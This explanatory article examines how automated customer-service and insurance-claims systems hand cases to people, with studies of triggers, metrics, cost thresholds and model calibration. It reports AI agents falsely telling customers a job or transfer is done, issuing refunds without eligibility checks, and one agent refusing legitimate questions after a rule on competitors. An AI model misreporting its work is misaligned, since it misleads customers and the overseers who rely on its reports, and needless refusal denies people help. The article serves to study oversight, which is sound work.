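# When automated customer service and claims systems hand cases to people, and what this teaches about overseeing AI agents

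## How automated service and claims systems pass cases to people

In automated customer service, software handles customers' requests. A phone menu might read out a balance, a chat window might answer questions about delivery, and a program might check a return and pay the refund. Insurers use similar software to settle simple claims. Each of these systems is a *narrow agent*, an automated system that handles a limited set of tasks. Hardly any narrow agent finishes every case it receives, because some requests fall outside its rules or abilities and there are others the company does not want a machine to settle. Passing such a case to a member of staff is called *escalation*.

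Companies automate mainly to save money. In ICMI's *IVR Myths Busted* (2013), an executive at a firm that sells phone menus said a call to a live employee costs 100 times as much as one the menu handles. The figure is old and comes from a vendor, but nobody in the trade doubts that live calls cost more. A 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner, cited in Communications of the ACM's *Automating Call Centers with AI*, found that 64% of customers would prefer companies not to use AI for customer service. Their top concern was the difficulty of reaching a person. Passing cases to employees too readily gives up the savings, but doing so too rarely leaves people stuck or results in payments the company should not have made.

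When should the system hand a case to a person? How does escalation affect the people who receive the cases, once the easy ones no longer reach them? How much of what companies have learned from refunds and claims applies to AI agents with wider powers, which may work for hours with no customer waiting to complain?

### A refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that her headphones arrived broken and she wants her money back. At intake, the system receives the message and matches it to an account, usually by email address or by name and postcode. It then classifies the message as a refund request rather than, say, a question about a late parcel. Older systems classify by menu choice or keyword, while newer ones use a language model, which can ask a follow-up question before it chooses a category.

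Then the system attempts an answer or an action. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk with a written procedure for even a simple refund. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item, check that the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount, and reply only with what its findings support. If the order is not eligible, the agent must escalate. The simulated cases include expired return windows, restocking fees, orders that belong to someone else and orders already refunded. The payment tool does not enforce the procedure. It will pay a refund even if nobody checked eligibility, as Mohammadi notes a real payment system would, and the customer then gets the same reply, word for word, as after a proper check.

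At some point the system has to decide whether to keep the case or hand it to a person. The simplest design asks the customer. *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues, 2022) describes a bot tested on people playing a computer-repair game. The bot rephrased each question and asked whether it had understood, then gave its answer and asked whether that had helped. It got only one try, and a "no" at either point sent the customer to the human operator. Other systems follow a written rule about scope, or escalate when their estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold, which is set according to how serious each kind of mistake is. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that uses signals in the conversation to propose an escalation, then accepts or rejects the proposal under a fixed policy. The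 policy relies on running counts kept across the whole exchange, so a single keyword is not enough to bring in a person.

In the last step, a person takes over the case. In a *warm transfer*, the first handler passes on the context, while in a *cold transfer* the customer has to start again. Customers in a survey by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, preferred warm transfers even when they meant a longer wait. In the system that Oshrat and colleagues built, customers moved up the human operator's queue while they were still talking to the bot, so they lost no time if the bot failed.

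### Phone menus, scripted chatbots and language-model agents

Three generations of automated service and claims systems are in use, often within the same company. They differ in what they can do, and perhaps more in how they fail to pass cases to people.

A phone menu, or interactive voice response (IVR) system, offers a fixed list of options and carries out a few set transactions. ICMI, a training body for call centres, sorts transfers from the menu to staff into three kinds. Some follow a business rule, such as transferring every account flagged for fraud. Others happen because the caller presses zero. The menu software triggers the rest after too many input errors or timeouts. If none of these transfers happens, the caller hangs up knowing that nobody has helped.

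A scripted chatbot replaces the spoken list with a decision tree or a table of keywords that trigger prepared replies. It can answer typed questions, but only those its designers foresaw. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, collected complaints about such systems in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). It warned that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses the right words, and it described "doom loops" in which the bot repeats itself and offers no way to reach a person. One complainant had received a debt collection notice from a company but had no account there. The phone line asked for account details, and the chat kept redirecting to a login page. The script had no branch for people who were not customers, so the complainant could not get through to staff.

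Agents built on language models are different in kind because they can read an unforeseen request and act on it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested such agents in a simulated shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agents had a policy document and 15 software tools, seven of which could change the shop's records, and a second language model played the customer. GPT-4o, the best model of the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and had only about a 25% chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts. Today's models are far stronger, but the scoring method has lasted. It compares the shop's database at the end with the database as it should have been, and ignores how the conversation sounded.

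That comparison exposes a failure that menus and scripts hardly ever produce, in which the agent writes that the job is done when it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs by models from eight families on the successor to τ-bench. These false reports made up 44–52% of failures in the settings where only the agent could see and change the records, and 3% in a setting where the simulated customer could check the result. These are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. When such an agent fails, it often gives no one a reason to escalate. A handover can fail in the same way, because the agent can write "I am transferring you now" without calling the transfer tool.

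So companies can rely less on customers to notice failures promptly. A caller lost in a phone menu knows it at once, but if an AI agent tells a customer it has issued a refund when it hasn't, the customer may not find out until a bank statement arrives weeks later.

### The same path for an insurance claim

An insurance claim follows much the same course. The policyholder reports a loss and supplies a date, a cause, and photographs or invoices. The system checks whether the policy was in force on that date, whether it covers that kind of loss, how much is payable after the deductible, and whether anything in the file resembles known fraud. If every check passes and the amount is below a limit the insurer has set, the system pays. Handling a claim from start to finish without a human decision is called *straight-through processing*. If a check fails, the file goes to a claims adjuster, the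 employee who investigates losses and decides what the insurer owes.

A shopper in a chat window can demand a person, but a claimant has typically sent in a form and is waiting for a letter. The insurer's own rules therefore almost entirely determine which claims are escalated. When the system wrongly keeps a case, the resulting payment or refusal looks like any other.

### Counting 100 conversations

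Companies judge these systems by a few rates with similar names. An invented example shows how they differ. In one week, a shop's refund system starts 100 conversations, which end as follows.

| How the conversation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| The system solved the problem | 45 |
| The customer gave up | 15 |
| The system closed the case with a wrong or unfinished answer | 10 |
| The system passed the case to a person | 30 |

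The *escalation rate*, the share of cases the system starts that it passes to a person, is 30%. The *containment rate*, the share that never reach a person, is the other 70%. The *resolution rate*, the share in which the customer's problem was solved without a person, is 45%. The remaining 25% of cases were contained but not resolved.

A *repeat contact* is a customer coming back about the same problem within a set period. If 12 of those 25 customers return within seven days, the shop sees a repeat-contact rate of 17% among its 70 contained conversations. That rate is useful but understates failures, because the other 13 customers had the same trouble and did not return. Some decided the money was not worth the effort, and others have not yet noticed that it never arrived.

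A *missed escalation* is a case the system kept although a person should have handled it. These cases only partly overlap with the 25. A customer who gave up because she found the receipt in another bag did not need a person, while the 45 satisfied customers may include one who received a refund that a person should have refused, because the system skipped the eligibility check. Developers can measure missed escalations directly only where they know which cases needed a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports a recall above 90% for handovers by a language-model agent that questions distressed customers and routes them. This means the agent kept fewer than one in ten of the cases that needed a person.

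A conversation can end pleasantly with the customer's requests unresolved. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) prints a test conversation from τ-bench in which a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, all from the same order. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent agrees to all three requests and files the return, which changes the order's status, so the shop's software rejects the exchanges. The agent then offers to transfer the customer to a person, but she declines, says thank you and leaves. The return was the better deal for her ($54.04 against $41.64), but the agent never told her she had to choose. The conversation counts as contained by the definitions above, even though two of the three requests failed.

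Vendors' dashboards would count it differently. Zendesk, which sells service software, treats as "deflected" any conversation that does not end in escalation, even one that ends with the bot's default reply. Zendesk warns on its help page that its stricter category, "AI agent-handled", still includes customers who dropped off or were unhappy. In Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*, a session is "resolved" if the customer answers yes to a closing survey or leaves without answering it. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* separates a "hard" resolution, which the customer confirms, from a "soft" one, where the customer exits without asking for more help. Twilio's *IVR analytics* defines containment as the share of callers who resolve their issue, which removes the distinction between containment and resolution. Under the looser rules, the shop's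 45% could rise towards 70% even if no more customers got refunds.

Even a reform can raise the number. The ICMI article criticises vendors for counting people who hang up on hold as "satisfied", and proposes a standard formula: take the transfers, subtract those that a business rule required, divide by all calls, and count the remaining share of calls as the menu's successes. If 10 of the shop's 30 escalations followed such a rule, the formula gives 80%. This is a fair measure of whether the software did what its owner designed it to do, but it has little to do with whether customers got help, since everyone who hangs up partway through the menu still counts as a success.

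Some businesses that buy these systems want to know whether customers come back after the software counts their cases as resolved. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a post on Intercom's customer forum, a user asked for a count of customers who open a new conversation within a set time, because the software assumes a case is resolved when the customer stops replying. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), another user asked about customers who return by another route. According to that user, Intercom stops charging for a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation. If the customer phoned instead, the case would still be counted as resolved and the business would still be charged.

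### The gatekeeper

Researchers in service operations, the branch of management science that studies queues and staffing, were working on this problem long before chatbots could do much. They call the first handler a *gatekeeper*, a person or machine that solves what it can and refers the rest to an expert. In the standard model, from Shumsky and Pinker's *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (2003), the gatekeeper diagnoses each problem and then either treats it or refers it, and treatment is less likely to succeed as problems grow more complex. The best referral rate for the firm depends on what treatment costs at each level, and it need not be low. But only the gatekeeper knows how hard each case is and how able they are to solve it. Shumsky and Pinker found that a bonus based on referral rates alone does not always produce the best result, and that the firm may also have to reward the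 number of customers served.

Human gatekeepers vary widely in how often they transfer cases. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) reports transfer rates from 3.8% to 36.9% among employees handling the same type of request at one US bank's call centre. In the paper's laboratory experiments, participants who paid a penalty for each transfer cut their transfers by more than the penalty justified. Managers who penalise escalation may therefore get too little of it.

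Dada and colleagues extend the model to chatbots. A human gatekeeper who spends ten minutes on a hopeless case keeps the next caller waiting, so it is better to give up early when the queue is long. A chatbot's time costs the firm almost nothing, and in their model it tries every solution its developers have programmed before it transfers anyone. The firm then mainly has to choose how much to spend on training the bot. They also assume that a chatbot can't brief the person who takes over, which fits scripted chatbots better than agents that can write a summary. The customer still has to sit through each failed attempt, and in their numerical examples every period spent with the bot counts against the service.

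## The signals that trigger an escalation

Systems on the market escalate before they have run out of things to try, unlike the chatbot in Dada and colleagues' model. The help page for Fin, Intercom's AI agent, lists as triggers direct requests for a person, anger, repetition and sensitive topics, along with any rule a business writes about its own data, such as an order total above some amount. Any trigger may fail to fire on a case that needs a person, or may fire on one the system could have finished.

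### An explicit request for a person

One trigger is a customer's request to talk to a person, though this misses customers who want a person but don't ask. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, compared a week of conversations from a working appointment-booking assistant with a research dataset of staged dialogues. Requests for a person were frequent in the real conversations and almost absent from the staged ones, so staged dialogues are a poor test of this trigger.

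When a system escalates because a customer asks for a person, false alarms come from ambiguous words. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes how the company, which sells customer-service software, put its own AI agent on its help site in autumn 2024. In the first week, the launch team gave only 10% of logged-in users access and read the resulting conversations by hand, fewer than 150 of them. Some customers wanted help with their "live chat", or with a product called "Digital Engagement". The agent misread these requests as demands for a "support engineer", Salesforce's name for its human support staff. "Live chat" can mean a way of reaching a person, but it is also a tool that Salesforce's customers use in their own businesses, and they can hardly report a problem with it without using those words. Salesforce gives no count of these errors. Reading the conversations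 mattered because, in a report on escalations, the errors would look like customers who had asked for a human.

When a customer's message is unclear, a system can ask a question before transferring the case. For example, if a customer writes "agent" or "support" and the meaning is ambiguous, Fin offers to transfer them to a person instead of doing so immediately. But Intercom warns that most customers accept such an offer even when the software could have solved the problem. Asking about the problem ("Are you having trouble with your live chat?") would probably lead to fewer needless transfers.

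Even a correctly triggered escalation can leave staff without the information they need to help. Bengal's post on Intercom's forum, *How to handle users avoiding or circumventing Fin?*, describes customers who get past the bot before stating their problem. Their cases sit in a triage queue until reception staff contact the customers to find out what they wanted. An Intercom engineer suggested instructing the bot to ask what the problem is before it escalates. One such question is reasonable, but several would bring back the "doom loops" that the CFPB described.

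### Keywords

A keyword trigger fires when a message contains a word on a list. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested the list that their company, Telepathy Labs, was using to detect frustrated callers. It consisted mainly of profanity, insults and words for negative emotions. Three staff members labelled 555 conversations as frustrated or not. The list's *precision*, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 100%, but its *recall*, the share of frustrated conversations it caught, was 1%. The published scores imply that about a third of the conversations were frustrated, so the list caught between one and three of them, and the precision figure is based on only those few alarms.

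People talking to a machine are brief. Their turns in this data averaged about three words, and they showed frustration mostly by repeating themselves. In one example, the system offered a caller the next free slot even though the caller could come only after 6 p.m. A filter for swear words would not have caught the caller's answer.

Adding ordinary words to the list catches more people but also causes false alarms. One sample instruction for Fin sends customers to a person if they mention a competitor's name. Salesforce had trouble with a similar instruction, though it concerned refusals rather than escalations. After the team told the agent not to discuss competitors, the agent refused to answer a customer's questions about connecting Microsoft Teams.

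### Detected frustration

Software can instead estimate a customer's mood from the whole message or conversation. For example, Alibaba's monitoring algorithm escalates when it detects frustration or scepticism, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026).

Older tools were bad at detecting frustration. In the test by Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, a standard sentiment model that read full conversations caught 92% of the frustrated ones but also flagged 89% of the others, partly because it counted the assistant's own "I'm sorry" as negative. GPT-4o did much better. It caught 96% of the frustrated conversations, and 74% of the conversations it flagged were frustrated. Many of its false alarms came from long negotiations over appointment times, where a caller who calmly turns down one slot after another looks angry in a transcript.

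Newer studies are less encouraging, even with stronger models. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used GPT-5.4 to read support conversations from a fundraising platform and compared its readings with customers' ratings of 3,911 of them. A flag for negative tone was right 29% of the time and caught 30% of the low ratings. When the model was asked to estimate satisfaction instead, its flags were right 51% of the time but still caught only 31% of the low ratings. Potteiger works for a company that sells this kind of analysis, so he had little reason to understate the second result. One customer wrote civil messages about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and then left a rating of 1 out of 5.

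Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, found something similar in 107 ordinary ChatGPT dialogues whose users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. They scored methods of detecting this dissatisfaction by precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and GPT-5.1, reading only the user's next message, scored about 26%. Some methods improved when they could compare that message with the one before. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for a shop's Instagram bio, replied only "SHORTER". The dataset is small and contains no customer service as such.

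The 2024 result probably differs from the later ones because of how the conversations were labeled. Telepathy Labs' staff marked the frustration they could see in a transcript, which a good language model can also detect, while customers' own judgments also reflect things they never wrote down. *Helping Customers in Distress* is consistent with this explanation. When a language model and bank staff rated the same conversations, they agreed 79–92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration.

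### Low confidence

A confidence trigger escalates a case when the system's own estimate that its answer is right falls below a threshold. It misses errors the system is confident about. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some language models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, and that the direction also depends on the subject. An overconfident model acts on cases it should have escalated, and an underconfident one sends staff cases it could have handled. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore find that its escalation rate changes even if its rules stay the same.

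*Evidence-in-the-Loop* gives examples of both errors from a financial platform, although the model there was choosing between answering and asking another question. One customer had moved an asset between two accounts, and it had disappeared. The model chose a narrow help article about transfers when it should have asked for details. Another customer wrote "Unfreeze my withdrawal", and the model replied with a generic question even though the platform had an article on withdrawal restrictions.

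### Repeated failed turns

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives two main reasons to bring in a person. One is that the agent has failed too many times, for instance by not understanding the customer after several attempts. Fin offers to transfer a customer to a person when the customer repeats the same thing across three turns. Repeats are easy to count once the system has decided which messages mean the same thing.

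Under the rule in *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), escalation is due when a customer raises the same unresolved request at least three times, whether word for word, rephrased, or as a complaint that nothing has worked. A message does not count as a repeat if it adds a new constraint, a new question, or information that changes the situation.

One of their test conversations shows how fine the distinction can be. A customer asks for a refund on a blender that hasn't arrived. The agent suggests checking the tracking, which shows that someone signed for the parcel three days ago, and the customer asks for the refund again. The agent suggests asking the neighbours, but the customer already has, and asks a third time. A program applying the rule counted three requests and marked escalation as due. The rule as written didn't require escalation, because the second message had turned a lost parcel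 into a disputed delivery. Many managers would still want a person to look into a parcel that a stranger may have signed for, but this trigger measures only repetition.

It also misses customers who give up after one bad answer, and those who don't repeat themselves because the agent falsely told them the refund was on its way. The appointment negotiations produce false alarms here too, since it is normal to turn down five slots before accepting a sixth.

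### Listed topics

Some subjects trigger an escalation however well the conversation is going. Intercom suggests escalating requests for medical, legal and financial advice, which its AI agent, Fin, already declines to personalise. If no staff are on duty, the customer receives only Fin's refusal.

The system has to recognise the topic first, and customers do not always name it. Someone who paid a builder who then vanished may not know whether they were scammed or have an ordinary dispute. NatWest, a British bank, built the agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* for such cases. It asks questions and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. A second component, also a language model, checks for reasons to leave the automated chat, including signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. If it finds one, it directs the customer elsewhere, for example to a specialist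 team's phone line.

NatWest had no labelled chat logs to test the agent on, so its researchers simulated customers using language models prompted with transcripts of real phone calls and details of the transactions involved. In about 3,000 simulated cases, the agent running on GPT-5 classified 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu, but the researchers do not give the menu's own accuracy. When bank specialists tested the agent over several rounds, the gain was 16%.

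The agent's recall of over 90% on handoffs comes from a separate test on a set of trigger phrases, where precision was also above 90%. The researchers do not report how many phrases the test included or what share called for a handoff, and no live customers took part. A phrase written to signal vulnerability is presumably easier to spot than a frightened customer's passing remark.

### Limits on money and authority

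OpenAI's other main reason for bringing in a person is a high-risk action, such as cancelling an order, making a payment or authorising a large refund. The guide suggests rating each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change records, whether the change can be undone, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. This trigger depends on the action the agent is about to take, so the customer's tone and honesty don't affect it.

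A company can also enforce such limits outside the agent. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a product from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that intercepts each request an agent makes to a tool and allows or denies it under written rules. AWS says the check applies however the developer built the agent, because it sits between the agent and its tools. A denied request becomes an escalation only if someone connects the denial to a queue that staff work through.

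A limit on refund amounts doesn't test whether a refund is correct. It lets through every wrong refund below the limit, including the kind Mohammadi simulates, in which the agent pays without checking eligibility. It also stops correct refunds above the limit, such as one for a £900 laptop that arrived in two pieces, which an employee would approve in seconds.

### When the model proposes and fixed rules decide

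A spending limit needs no interpretation, but most other triggers depend on how a model interprets the conversation. In the system from *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, the model only makes a proposal, and ordinary program code decides whether to escalate based on how many times the customer has asked for a person and how many clarifying questions have been asked. These counts reset when the customer changes the subject, so complaints about a withdrawal do not count toward escalating a later question about tax.

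This guards against a single ambiguous message like "live chat". It also gives the company firmer control, because a number in program code has a predictable effect, while an instruction to a language model may not. For example, Intercom's Fin accepts both fixed rules about data fields and guidance in plain language, but Intercom warns that guidance against escalating may not work when a customer clearly asks for a person.

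Fixed rules can still depend on guesses. One of Intercom's sample rules escalates whenever the detected sentiment is negative, and Potteiger's results show how unreliable that detection can be. A gate that only accepts or rejects proposals also can't help a customer when the model proposes nothing, unless some rules can start an escalation themselves. There is little evidence yet on how much gating helps. Reviewers of the financial platform's live service judged 89.5% of sessions correct under the new workflow and 79% under the old one, in samples of 1,508 sessions each. But the two samples came from different entry points, and the researchers did not score handoffs separately.

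### Was it warranted, and did it happen?

Mazza and Levi score escalation by asking separately whether the conversation warranted one and whether the agent's final reply connected the customer with a person. The agent acted correctly if both answers are yes or both are no. Their 286 test conversations are split almost equally among the four combinations: 74 warranted an escalation and got one, 69 warranted one but did not get it, 70 got one without warranting it, and 73 neither warranted nor got one.

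Separating the questions makes the judgement easier to automate. When a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, gave a single verdict on the whole conversation, it was right 56% of the time. SCOPE, which breaks a policy into narrower questions and refines their wording, raised this to 82%. With the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 69% to 95%.

The second question also needs a careful definition of escalation. One version of their program counts opening a support ticket for a specialist as an escalation, but not giving customers a phone number to call themselves. By that standard, some of NatWest's handoffs might not count. The program also checks only the text of the reply, so a company scoring its own system should use its transfer log to confirm that the transfers the agent announced actually happened.

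### Counting the errors in 1,000 conversations

Suppose a system handles 1,000 conversations, 100 of which need a person, and it escalates with 90% precision and 90% recall. Recall of 90% means that it escalates 90 of the 100. Because precision is also 90%, those 90 are 90% of all its escalations, so it escalates 100 conversations in total.

| | Needed a person | Did not need a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
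| Escalated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Kept by the system | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system misses ten escalations and makes ten needless ones. Staff notice the needless ones because they have to deal with them, but the missed ones are scattered among 900 conversations they may never read. The overall accuracy of 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that never escalated anything would score 90%.

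Weaker signals do far worse. If we use a low rating as a rough stand-in for needing a person, the negative-tone flag that Potteiger tested would miss 70 of the 100 cases that need one and add about 73 needless escalations. GPT-5.4's satisfaction estimate would miss 69 and add about 30. Companies can catch more of these cases by escalating when any one of several triggers fires, but the false alarms also add up. Intercom tells its customers that the more escalation guidance they write, the more often the software escalates.

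Precision also depends on the share of conversations that need a person. Suppose a developer measures 90% precision and 90% recall on a test set in which half the conversations need one, roughly the mix that Mazza and Levi used. The system then wrongly escalates one in ten of the conversations it should keep. If it errs at the same rate in the example above, where it should keep 900 conversations, it makes 90 needless escalations instead of ten. It still catches 90 of the 100 conversations that need a person, but its precision falls to 50%.

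## Calculating when a case should go to a person

Precision and recall count every error of the same kind equally, whatever it costs. A needless escalation costs a few minutes of someone's wages, while failing to escalate a case that needed a person can lead the shop to pay a refund it didn't owe or lose a customer. Once a company estimates the cost of each kind of error, it can calculate how high the system's confidence should be before it acts alone.

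### The break-even point

Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo and Harang Ju set out the calculation for language-model agents in *Act or Escalate?*. Let p be the chance that the action the system has in mind is right. Passing the case to a person costs c_l, the price of that person's time. Acting alone costs nothing if the action is right and c_w if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p) × c_w. The system should escalate when the person's time is cheaper:

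c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

The system should escalate a case whenever p, the probability that its action is right, is below 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of a person's time and c_w is the cost of a wrong action. If a person's time costs $8 per case and a wrong action costs $80, the threshold is 1 − 8/80, or 90%.

| Chance of being right | Average cost of acting | Cost of escalating | Cheaper choice |
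|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $12 | $8 | Escalate |
| 90% | $8 | $8 | Either |
| 95% | $4 | $8 | Act |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A shop where a person's time costs $2 and a mistake costs $20 should use the same 90% threshold. If a mistake costs less than the person's time, the threshold falls below zero and the system should never escalate.

The rule goes back to Chow's reject rule of 1970, from pattern recognition, the field that builds machines to sort inputs into classes. Chow's machine could decline to classify an input, at a cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes, in which c is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. If c is 0.2, the machine should commit to a class only when its probability is above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96, so a company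 doesn't need exact probabilities as long as it knows which side of the threshold each case falls on.

### What overconfidence costs

A system is well *calibrated* if it is right about as often as it predicts, so that about 90 of every 100 cases it rates at 90% are decided correctly. A company can check this on old cases. If staff review 200 refunds that the system rated at 95% and find that 170 were correct, the system was right only 85% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, those refunds should have gone to a person.

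DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost. A system that overrates every case by 10 points treats an 80% case as a 90% case, so its 90% threshold is effectively 80%. It therefore keeps the 85% case from the table, which costs $12 on average, when handing it to a person would cost $8.

Suppose 1,000 cases have true chances spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the costs are still $8 and $80.

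| Bias in the system's confidence | Real threshold | Total cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $7,200 | none |
| 5 points too high | 85% | $7,400 | $200 |
| 10 points too high | 80% | $8,000 | $800 |
| 20 points too high | 70% | $10,400 | $3,200 |
| 10 points too low | 100% | $8,000 | $800 |

Doubling the bias quadruples the loss, because the system keeps twice as many cases that it should have passed on, and the additional ones lose more money each. Sending all 1,000 cases to staff would cost $8,000, so in this example a system that is overconfident by 10 points saves nothing, and one that is overconfident by 20 points costs more than having no system. A real caseload probably has more easy cases than this one. An underconfident system would send all of those to staff, so underconfidence would cost more than the table suggests.

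### When the person can be wrong too

The calculation so far assumes that the person is always right, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's preference as the correct answer. The extension of their formula below uses the same arithmetic but does not come from their paper.

Let e be the chance that the person gets the case wrong, at the same cost c_w. Escalating now costs c_l + e × c_w, and the system should escalate when p is below

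1 − c_l/c_w − e

If the person errs on 5% of such cases, the threshold drops from 90% to 85%. In the 85% case, acting and escalating then both cost $12 on average, because escalating costs $8 in time plus $4 in expected mistakes.

Escalation pays only if the person is more accurate than the system by more than c_l/c_w, which is 10 percentage points here. The comparison should use the person's accuracy on that kind of case, because staff who make mistakes in 2% of their work overall may make them in 15% of the disputes that the software finds hard. If the system would be right 80% of the time on such a dispute and the person 85%, escalating costs $8 and gains five points of accuracy, worth $4, so on cost alone the system should keep the case despite its 20% error rate.

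That conclusion depends on the person having no other advantages. Often the person can also phone the courier or ask a colleague, which lowers e. But e can also rise over the years if staff lose practice, and the threshold would then fall further.

### Eight models, eight thresholds

A company can write the threshold into program code, or it can leave the decision to the language model. In the second case the model behaves as though it had a threshold of its own, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured it. Their paper, from April 2026, covers eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models made yes-or-no predictions from five large datasets of human decisions:

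- whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking
- whether a lender would approve a loan
- whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer would rate higher
- whom a self-driving car should save in an accident

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a scenario with a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to estimate the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call the *implicit threshold*. A model with a high implicit threshold escalates readily, even when it is probably right.

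The right-hand column below uses the formula in reverse to show how much a mistake would have to cost, relative to a person's time, for each threshold to be best.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 to 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 to 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 to 1 |
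| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 to 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line never falls to one half, so by that line those two models would escalate most cases even if the hint put accuracy at 100%. The prompts in this part of the study gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is a mistake, but a company can't predict them. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 points, though both models come from the same developer, and neither a model's size nor its design predicted whether it would tend to escalate. In the accident dilemmas, which the researchers analysed separately, escalation rates were between 68% and 100%, and the hints made little difference.

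The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing its escalation rate with its rates at each stated accuracy. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it had when told "90%", they took 90% as its estimate. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The method is indirect, and for several models the escalation rate did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose, so individual estimates may be rough.

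A model can look well calibrated on average and still be badly calibrated on particular kinds of cases. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, and it was right 78% of the time. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments, so no single correction would fix both. An older paper on pattern recognition, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A shop could use one threshold for refunds and another for address changes, each set from its own record of past mistakes.

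A company also can't use a model's overconfidence to predict how often it will escalate. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but still escalated more readily than almost any other model, because its confidence threshold for handling a case itself was so high.

### Telling a model what mistakes cost

An obvious remedy is to state the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They then counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost, given the accuracy stated in the hint.

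| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning allowed | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless the model could also reason at length before answering. Reasoning without stated costs made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the runs without it, so small differences mean little.

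Even the best result, 87.1%, leaves about one decision in eight wrong. The task was easy, since the prompt gave both the accuracy and the cost ratio, and the model only had to work out whether the accuracy was above or below 75%. One line of code would get this right every time, which is a good reason to let the model supply an estimate and leave the comparison to fixed rules, as the financial platform in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* does with its counts of clarifying questions.

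Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B (trained it further) on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The examples covered ratios from 2 to 50. Afterwards the model made the lower-cost choice in 98–100% of tests, including all the tests on film ratings, which its training had not included.

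Without the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model followed the same steps but used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. At very high cost ratios this hardly mattered, because almost any estimate leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4 to 1, where the threshold is 75%, the model chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply the formula, but not to judge its own accuracy.

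In a real service, the hint most plausibly comes from the company's own history, such as the share of past "item arrived broken" refunds that the system handled correctly. The company won't have that history for new products or new kinds of fraud.

### How often current models guess

The models in those experiments are small or have since been replaced. The nearest evidence for current models comes from a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct, and "I'm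 not certain" counts as declining.

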